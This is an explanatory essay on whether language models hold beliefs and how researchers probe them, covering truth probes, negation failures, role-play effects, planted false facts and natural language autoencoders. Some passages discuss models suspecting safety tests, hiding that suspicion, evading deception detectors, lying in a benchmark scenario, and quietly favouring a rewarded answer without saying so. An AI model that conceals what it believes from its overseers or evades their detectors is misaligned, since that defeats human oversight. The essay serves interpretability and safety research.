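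They support this with a lesson from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric fields they produce. When two of them meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. The scientists realised only after observing fish catching prey that signals from prey are narrow, and that the broad signals are mostly communication from other fish. When they then applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

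For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training, prompts, tools and conversation length. They cite a study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics and then checked whether they chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. But the study didn't vary what was at stake, so it doesn't separate belief from acceptance either.

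Friedman and Duede are right that the difference between belief and acceptance appears only across contexts, but researchers could look for it in internal states as well as in behaviour. They could record the coding agent's activations while varying how serious it would be to damage the database, and again while varying the evidence that the database was real. A state that changed with the evidence but not with the seriousness of the damage would look like a belief, whereas one that faded as the damage became less serious would look like an acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for a probe would be a research task in itself, which is a practical difficulty and not an objection in principle. They also grant that internal methods are worth pursuing, though they don't expect them to provide most of the answer.

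Still, inspection depends on behaviour to identify what a state is about. Before researchers can ask how a state responds to stakes and evidence, they need some reason to think it concerns whether the database is real. They can get this from cases where the agent's behaviour makes clear which things the agent takes to be real.

### Calibrating on easy cases

A method that initially depends on behaviour can later go beyond it. People can calibrate a mercury thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then use it to measure temperatures they have no other way of knowing. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a similar approach for beliefs. Researchers would first find a state that meets the criteria on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. They could then use that state to look for false beliefs, or for the model's view on questions nobody knows the answer to.

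This is a good reply to Friedman and Duede because it still puts behaviour first. Researchers would calibrate the method on cases where behaviour is trustworthy, such as plain questions that the model has no reason to answer falsely, or sets of decisions that all point to the same credence. They would then apply it where behaviour is untrustworthy, such as when a model may be hiding its suspicion that it is being tested.

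How well a method tested on easy cases works on hard ones depends on how similar the cases are. Calibrating a mercury thermometer in a kitchen would not reveal that mercury freezes at about −39°C. With language models, the most obvious danger is that, in the cases people can check, the method may have been measuring what people would conclude rather than what the model believes. Collecting more easy cases would not help with this.

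The model might also use different mechanisms in the hard cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* imagines a model that is just a giant table of questions and stored answers. Some of the answers might be lies, but nothing in the table would link them, so a detector trained on some of the lies could not find the rest. A less artificial example is a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. It may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any part of the program representing that kind of attack.

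A third danger is that the model learns to evade the method. Chalmers expects that a sophisticated system could find many ways around a thought log. This could happen without the model planning it. If developers kept training a model until a detector stopped registering suspicion, they might remove the suspicion or only move it to where the detector couldn't register it.

Researchers could catch some of these failures. If a detector indicates that a model thinks a scenario is staged, they can give the model good evidence that the scenario is real. The detector's reading should then change, and so should any behaviour that depended on the suspicion. If the reading changes but the model's behaviour never changes with it, the detector has probably found something other than a belief.

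### Testing a detector without knowing the answers

Researchers can measure how often a detector is right in hard cases only if they already know what the model believes in some of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that we don't yet have enough such cases, so nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic deception. The paper doesn't claim that they will fail.

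In one example from Ren and colleagues' honesty benchmark, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security incident. When the President asks about a possible breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that all is well, but it also describes its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When asked who had probably written prompts from the benchmark, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark labels the answer about the breach as dishonest. If Gemini thought it was writing fiction, a detector that found no intent to deceive would be right, but the benchmark would mark the detector wrong.

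In another case, the model's belief may have changed. The researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, saying "You can stop roleplaying now" was enough. They suggest that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed what it believed about itself. A tester who assumed that Gemini still knew it was Gemini would count every "I am Qwen" as a lie.

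Researchers could try to get round this by counting only the cases in which deception is explicit in a model's written reasoning, but a detector might then learn to recognise that kind of writing and miss any deception that the model doesn't write down. They could also try to train a model to believe a false claim, but they would still have to find out whether the model believed it.

A more promising idea is to test detectors in games where players benefit from lying. Two equally good players should each win about half the time. If one gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is providing useful information. This test doesn't require anyone to label statements as lies. The researchers warn that a detector could succeed by learning about the game instead. In Werewolf, for example, it might only learn to recognise werewolves, who have more reason to lie, so it would need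 to work in other games too. The method also shows only that a detector helps on average, not whether it is right about a particular statement.

Sometimes there may be no precise answer for a detector to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of someone who arrives at work and realises that they have left their keycard at home. Many propositions fit what they would say and do, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface, and there may be no further fact about which one they believe. This would not surprise a dispositionalist or an interpretationist. A representationalist might hope to find the exact proposition inside the person's head, but it may not be there either.

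This affects the blackmail test we began with. The translated words "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" could mean that Claude suspected a safety test, or that it suspected someone was trying to trick it with real consequences. Claude may also have had no settled view about which it was. In that case, the question "Does Claude believe that this is a safety test?" would have no correct answer to check a detector against, although "Does Claude take this situation at face value?" might still have one.

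## Do probes that separate true from false statements find beliefs?

Researchers looking for beliefs inside language models usually train a probe to distinguish statements they know to be true from ones they know to be false, using the model's activations, and then test it on new statements. If the probe works, the activations contain information about truth. That information might be the model's own belief, or it might be something that usually agrees with the truth, such as what a human observer would think. Some early probes relied on superficial cues such as the word "not". Later probes are better, and researchers have begun to test them on models that say things they may not believe.

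### Training a truth probe

The researchers run each statement through the model and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. A linear probe turns these numbers into a probability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the formula

*p* = *σ*(*w* · (*h* − *μ*))

where *h* is the list of activations for the statement, *μ* is the average over the training statements and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding up the results. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* until *p* is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Researchers call *w* a truth direction, because moving the activations along it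 raises *p*. A quicker method skips the training and sets *w* to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token in each layer. Suppose instead that there were only two, and that researchers trained a probe on ordinary statements like the first two in this table, which gave *w* = (1, 2). (The numbers are invented.)

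| Statement | *h* − *μ* | Score, *w* · (*h* − *μ*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.99 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −1 − 4 = −5 | 0.01 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0.05 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | −1 + 4 = 3 | 0.95 |

The probe is right about the first two statements and wrong about the last two. In this example, the first activation tracks truth. The second is positive whenever a sentence pairs a city with its real country, even if the sentence contains "not". The two activations always agreed in the training statements, so the probe used both, and it gave more weight to the second.

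### The trouble with "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to use a model's activations to classify statements as true or false. They used about 6,000 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. A classifier trained on five topics did well on the sixth, which suggested that the model represented truth in general.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. When they trained new probes on the original scientific facts and on negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated scientific facts was still only 53–60%.

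Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark replied with simpler, less ambiguous statements and linear probes. They found truth directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures, and shifting the activations along these directions could make a model call a false statement true. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negation. They described a statement's activations as approximately

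*a* = *μ* + *τg* + *τsk*

where *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Here *μ* is the average for statements of that kind, *g* is a direction that tracks truth in both kinds, and *k* is one whose meaning reverses when the statement contains "not". In the Paris example, *g* is (1, 0) and *k* is (0, 2). A probe trained only on ordinary statements mixes *g* and *k*. If the training includes negated statements as well, the effect of *k* cancels out, and weights such as (3, 0) classify all four statements correctly.

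The same reversal happens in real models. A common way to score a probe is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and one that ranks every pair backwards gives 0. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) fitted a direction to ordinary statements in a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The direction's AUC was 0.98 on other ordinary statements and 0.08 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.95 on the negated statements.

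Poulis and colleagues found that the problem also depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" got the negated versions almost perfectly backwards. By the middle layers, such probes classified them accurately. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, *g* and *k* were about equally strong, so their two-direction account may describe one stage of the model's processing. However, probing too early can't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, because they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model.

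### Searching without labels

A probe trained on human labels can only be as good as the labels. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which uses none. The researchers take pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and train a probe to give them probabilities that make sense together. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two statements in a pair, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

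*L* = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first part penalises outputs that don't add up to 1. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 add up to 1.5, so the penalty is 0.25. This part alone would allow a probe to output 0.5 for everything. The second part prevents that by penalising the smaller of the two outputs, so the penalty is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, but almost zero for 0.99 and 0.01.

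The second part of the loss also means that the probe's outputs are not credences. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, so training pushes the probe towards 0.99 and 0.01 even if the model is quite unsure. At best, CCS can show which of two statements a model believes, but not how strongly.

Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers. Accuracy fell to 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as ChatGPT. Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B. The loss was very low, but accuracy was only 50–57%. A CCS probe cannot score below 50% because researchers can always swap its two answers. Most of their probes had learned to detect negation. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for statements with it. Every pair contained one of each, so these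 outputs kept the loss low.

Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by adjusting the activations to hide which statement was negated, and a better adjustment might work. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out a problem that no adjustment would remove. For any property, such as being true and widely believed, the probability that a statement has it and the probability that it lacks it add up to 1. A probe that detected this property would therefore satisfy CCS as well as one that detected truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues later proved a stronger result, that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary one with exactly the same loss.

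### Widely accepted, or likely to be written

Labels don't remove this ambiguity, because statements whose truth is settled are usually also widely accepted and common in print.

The way models learn makes some of these alternatives quite plausible. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues have argued, from experiments in artificial settings, that a model can learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model has to predict different next lines for an encyclopedia than for a conspiracy website. It might therefore learn to represent something closer to "this is the kind of statement found in reliable texts" than to "this is true".

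An accurate probe might also find something the model itself doesn't rely on. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what their uncle says, because he is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what he believes. A probe is likewise trained to be right about the world, regardless of how the model uses the same information.

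In Vicidomini's study of 14 models with roughly half a billion to three billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly completed only 32% of a sample of facts from CounterFact, a dataset that includes such things as the mother tongue of obscure historical figures. Yet a probe on its activations could tell true from false versions of these facts with an AUC of 0.85. Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, so the model may have stored more facts than it could produce. But a probe could also do fairly well by matching French-sounding names to the French language, which requires no knowledge of the person.

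Vicidomini also tested how much of the information lay along a single direction, and the result varied by dataset. For 45 pairs of common facts that Qwen 2.5 1.5B demonstrably knew, one direction had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for a probe using all the activations. On CounterFact the figures were 0.79 and 0.85. On CounterFact combined with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, they were 0.64 and 0.84.

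This is what we'd expect if truth directions reflect what a model knows. Vicidomini also reports that, within each model family, the gap between the single direction and the full probe is smaller in models that know more. The study's own figures don't consistently support this. In both the Granite and Gemma families, the model that knew more had the larger gap.

### Four criteria, tested together

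Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for a belief: accuracy, use, uniformity and coherence. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested for all four with linear probes on a model's main activations and on single attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models went on to do, which is evidence of use. Training a probe on varied statements gave a direction that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard theories of belief, language models can have propositional attitudes.

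This is the most direct test of the criteria so far, and overall its results support the belief interpretation. Moderate coherence need not count heavily against that interpretation, since people's credences often break the laws of probability too. But it does make a single probe reading of one sentence weak evidence, so researchers should also test the sentence's negation and several paraphrases. However, as the vault example showed, a state that represented what people would conclude could also do well on all four criteria.

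Other studies suggest that models do not represent truth uniformly across all statements. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements that took different amounts of work to check. Probes trained on simple facts about cities also worked on negated facts and on combinations of two facts. They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes trained on a similar task with two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on the five-city task, while probes trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. The five-city activations therefore contained information about truth, but mostly along different directions from those the two-city probes had learned.

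The wording around a statement also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple facts, the best truth direction in some layers was almost perpendicular to the original one. They tested only models with up to nine billion parameters and didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions. A model that can't count the cities may have no belief about the answer for a probe to find.

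*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. It tested probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one kind often failed on another, but training on all of them together recovered a direction that worked broadly. Models therefore seem to have both general and specialised truth directions. Steering along the specialised directions affected the models more, so the direction that best satisfies Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion may not be the one the model uses most. That would make it harder to find a single state that meets all their criteria.

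### Irrelevant context and invented words

A person's belief about New York's climate should not change because someone types random letters. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether the outputs of truth probes are similarly stable. In one example, the model is given the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and then a claim that names either December or June as the month of New York's shortest day. The probe takes the model's activations at the claim as input.

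Relevant premises moved the readings in the right direction. For one probe on Llama 2 7B, the average reading was 0.50 without premises, 0.78 when the premises supported the claim, and 0.24 when they contradicted it. But unrelated premises moved the readings about 90% as far as relevant ones did, and premises made of random characters moved them just as far. Training the probe on examples that included premises roughly halved these errors.

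Schouten and colleagues also shifted a premise's activations along the truth direction, towards falsehood. This lowered the reading for claims that followed from the premise, by about ten percentage points at most, so the direction seems to play some part in how the model draws conclusions. However, they measured the effect along the same direction, not in what the model said or did.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 models using statements that are neither true nor false. Some came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented words, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of the neither-true-nor-false statements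 as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many of its classifications of real statements had changed.

Relabelling the fictional statements changed at most 8.2% of the verdicts in any subject. Relabelling the invented statements changed less than 5% of the verdicts about city locations, 12.2% of those about medical treatments and 40.6% of those about word definitions. Dies and colleagues conclude that models represent truth less stably when unfamiliar claims resemble facts.

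The make-up of the dataset helps explain the 40.6% figure. For word definitions, it had about 3,500 invented statements and about 2,500 that were really true, so after the relabelling most of the statements labelled "true" were invented. It's not surprising that a probe trained on those labels learned a different boundary between true and false. The experiment doesn't show that any model's beliefs changed, because the models' activations stayed the same.

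The same study also made a simpler and perhaps more useful measurement of how far apart the activations for different kinds of statement were. For statements about cities, false ones were 0.40 from true ones on the study's scale, invented ones 0.58 and fictional ones 2.28, so being fictional made a much bigger difference to the activations than being false did. The activations seem to reflect what kind of text a sentence belongs to, and a probe trained on true and false sentences from mixed sources could detect that instead of truth.

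### Speaking as Darwin

In all these tests, the models had no particular reason to treat a false statement as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models such a reason by having them play 15 characters whose beliefs differed from modern knowledge, including Charles Darwin in 1882. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. They compared these with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

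The researchers produced the characters in several ways. The lightest was to instruct the model to play the part. A stronger method was to fine-tune the model on 300 answers written in character. The strongest, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its usual ones, then trains it further on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, a narrow kind of harmful data. This gave the models the broadly "evil" character that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, an effect called emergent misalignment.

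A truth probe measured how far each method moved the readings for false statements, on a scale where 0 is the model's average reading for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. The researchers also presented a false claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. In the last row, the probe figure covers statements about historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover 13 kinds of statement.

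| Training | Rise in probe reading | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

An instruction to play the part also changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's output. When challenged about the aether in an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published, the fine-tuned Darwin stayed in character but backed down, replying, "I confess I am no physicist". So the model was usually performing the character's false beliefs without adopting them. Open Character Training had a deeper effect, and also left the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny modern facts.

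The probe's readings also loosely matched the models' behaviour on individual statements. The fine-tuned models defended about 7% of statements whose readings were one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The probe might instead have been detecting what Darwin would say. To test this, the researchers trained a separate probe to detect what a character would endorse, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

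Another of their results raises some doubt about the probe. After fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the characters would have believed had an average reading of 0.43. Fine-tuning had raised them by only 0.05, so they averaged about 0.38 in the original model, well above the 0 of an average false statement. The model may have been unsure whether the aether exists. Alternatively, the probe may partly measure how plausible a sentence sounds or how often people have written it, and many respectable old books describe the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

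The result for emergent misalignment has a similar weakness. One of the claims was that Pol Pot had acted reasonably in emptying the cities and that doing so had harmed nobody. This is partly a value judgement, so a higher probe reading might mean that the model had become more approving of atrocities, not that its beliefs about history had changed. The training also changed the truth direction considerably (the cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 would mean no change), so the researchers trained a new probe for each model. The old probe showed an equal or larger rise, so the new probes probably did not create the effect.

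### Conversations that reverse the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that role-play can have a much larger effect. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions with "Yes" or "No" already filled in, and trained a probe to tell from the activations at that word whether the answer was factual.

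The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a couple of examples, the probe's readings reversed, and it classified "Yes" as the factual answer to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" A game is unlikely to have changed the model's view of physics, so the probe had probably learned to detect which answer was the right one to *give*, which in ordinary conversations is the true one.

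The researchers therefore included opposite-day examples in the training, so that the probe had to find something that stayed the same when the expected answer changed. They then showed the model long conversations in which an AI claimed to be conscious, or talked about the spiritual power of chakras and finally declared itself a god. The new probe's readings for basic science stayed roughly the same throughout, but its readings for questions related to the conversation reversed, and the model came to represent false answers as factual. This happened even though another model had written the conversations and Gemma had only read them as if they were its own. Text clearly presented as a science-fiction story had a much weaker effect.

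This could mean that the model temporarily believed what its character said, or that the direction represents what is true *in this conversation*. The probe can't show which. Either way, a probe that is accurate at the start of a conversation may be badly wrong later, and checking it against basic science questions would not reveal the problem.

Sturgeon and colleagues may have found so little change partly because they mostly read the activations for a plain statement in the user's message, not for the model's own answer. That is probably not the whole explanation, because their results were similar when they put the statement in the model's turn. A more important difference may be that Lampinen and colleagues' conversations contained long arguments for the claims they tested, while an instruction to be Darwin contains no argument for the aether. If so, models may distinguish pretending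 from being persuaded.

### Planting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models genuinely believe false claims, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. In their most successful method, a language model wrote tens of thousands of documents in which the claim is true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned another model on these documents together with ordinary web pages. They compared this method with a prompt written to be as convincing as possible and with a direct edit to the weights that store the fact.

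Researchers tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.

Editing the weights worked poorly on almost every test. Prompting worked well in the related tasks, but the models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The models trained on documents used the claim and usually stood by it. One recalled the common recommendation of 350°F but still chose 450°F as better. Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as the mistake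 when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the planted claims. For all but the most absurd claims, the probe usually classified the planted version as true and the real fact as false. This happened both in the models trained on documents and in the prompted models, whose apparent belief collapsed under pressure.

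The prompted models resemble the lawyer who accepts a client's innocence for the purposes of the trial. They reasoned and acted as if the claim were true, then dropped it when someone questioned it. Friedman and Duede warned that a probe trained on true and false sentences might not distinguish believing something from accepting it, and in this case the probe did not. This is also a reason not to rely on such a probe to tell whether a model believes a scenario is genuine or is only going along with it.

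Another worry is that fine-tuning on thousands of documents makes certain phrases very familiar to the model, and a probe might respond to that familiarity. Negation provides a simple check. "Cakes do not bake best at 450°F" would sound familiar for the same reason, but a model that believes cakes do bake best at 450°F should represent the negated sentence as false. *Social Priors* (2026) used this check on models that had learned conflicting accounts of the world from different training texts. Negating the claims lowered the probe's reading for the account a model had learned and raised it for the three it had not, in all 12 cases that could be tested. The probe was fitted only once, to the original model, yet it still separated ordinary true and false statements in 15 fine-tuned versions, with a median AUC of 0.96. It was less reliable on individual statements than that figure may suggest,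 recognising just half of the true ones when the threshold was set so that only 1% of false ones passed as true.

### Hunting for traces of disbelief

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 unplanted facts for comparison. They then looked for any single direction that separated the planted falsehoods from the truths. Each time, they trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't succeed by memorising particular claims. They included the planted truths to keep the probe from just detecting which claims came from artificial documents. The table shows the results for the false claims that the model had learned from documents.

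| Kind of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | The probe missed all of them |
| Event before the end of that training | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | The probe missed three of the five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The probe detected them |
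| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The probe detected them |

For the most plausible claims, no linear probe of this kind could distinguish the planted belief from real knowledge. Together with the model's behaviour, this is good evidence that the model believed the claims, or at least that they had the same status in the model as the other things it had learned.

A positive result is harder to interpret. When Slocum and colleagues examined what one of these probes was using, they found features for truth and falsehood, but also for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. Their artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which the probe may have used. A model can store a fact with a trace of the odd documents it came from and still believe it, as people do with things they first read in a tabloid. But the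 researchers point out that a sufficiently capable model that knew about this training method could use such traces to work out which of its beliefs had been planted, and might then stop believing them.

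## Can internal states be translated into sentences a person can read?

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, which is a serious limit when nobody knows what to look for. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English, for no obvious reason. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using the tool from the blackmail example, which turns activations into English text. The text kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English message. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they found such examples when they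 looked.

### Asking questions about activations

Another way to get sentences out of activations is to train a model to answer questions about them. This requires activations whose content researchers already know. In LatentQA, a dataset that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, this knowledge comes from an instruction. A user might tell a model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. Researchers record activations from the conversation and pair them with questions that the instruction answers, such as how the assistant engages the user.

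In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained models, which they called activation oracles, on about a million examples. These included LatentQA, yes-or-no questions and exercises in predicting the text around an activation. A researcher can give an oracle an activation and ask whether the model it came from thinks it is in a test.

The wording of a question can suggest an answer to the oracle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also infer what text the model was reading and answer from that. Hu and Greenblatt saw signs of this in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* They gave an oracle the activations of a model that had to answer maths problems without writing any working.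 The oracle often produced a fluent solution that led to the right answer, but it seemed to do so just as often when the model had got the problem badly wrong, so it was probably solving the problems itself.

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, works without a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. Training goes as follows:

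1. Researchers run a text through the original model and record its activation *h* at one token in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a list of numbers, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to close matches.

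The error that training tries to reduce is

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where the double bars mean the distance between the two lists of numbers. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/*V*, where *V* is the error from always guessing the average activation. If *V* is 0.5 and *L* is 0.2, the NLA explains 60% of the variance. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models explained 60–80%.

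This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be in English, and in some early runs they became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They fine-tuned both copies on these guesses, and later penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from the style of the guesses.

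### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

No reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a person reading the descriptions will learn the truth, as Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "real" and "staged" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, but the descriptions would mislead a reader every time.

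The initial fine-tuning on ordinary English makes such a swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that they could paraphrase the descriptions or translate them into French with little harm to the reconstructions, so the two copies don't seem to be using a code hidden in the exact wording. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that in small artificial models, the two halves developed private codes in all five runs of standard training.

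A more common problem is that training penalises the verbaliser little for false details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested this by starting an NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on deliberately false descriptions. After reconstruction training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, although a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible. For the normal NLA, the figure was only 7.6%, down from 21% before reconstruction training. One likely explanation is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on only the part of each description about the last word still explained 67% of the variance.

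Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. The prompt supported 64% of its claims about general themes, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about specific details. For instance, when the model was reading a couplet about a carrot, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic looks for themes that repeat across the descriptions.

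Anyone can check these claims against the text, but claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check and may be less reliable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that makes two claims: that a state is active on words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to identify the activation, in which case the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

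### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

Researchers can test a description by editing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then steered the model with the difference between them. The model ended its line in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

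Steering with anything related to mice might make a model write "mouse", so the researchers also tried an edit that didn't mention the desired output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions, the model gave odd numbers much more often than with random steering.

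Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same steering would affect a representation of the instructions in the same way, whether or not the model believed them. Either way, the description referred to something that affected the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

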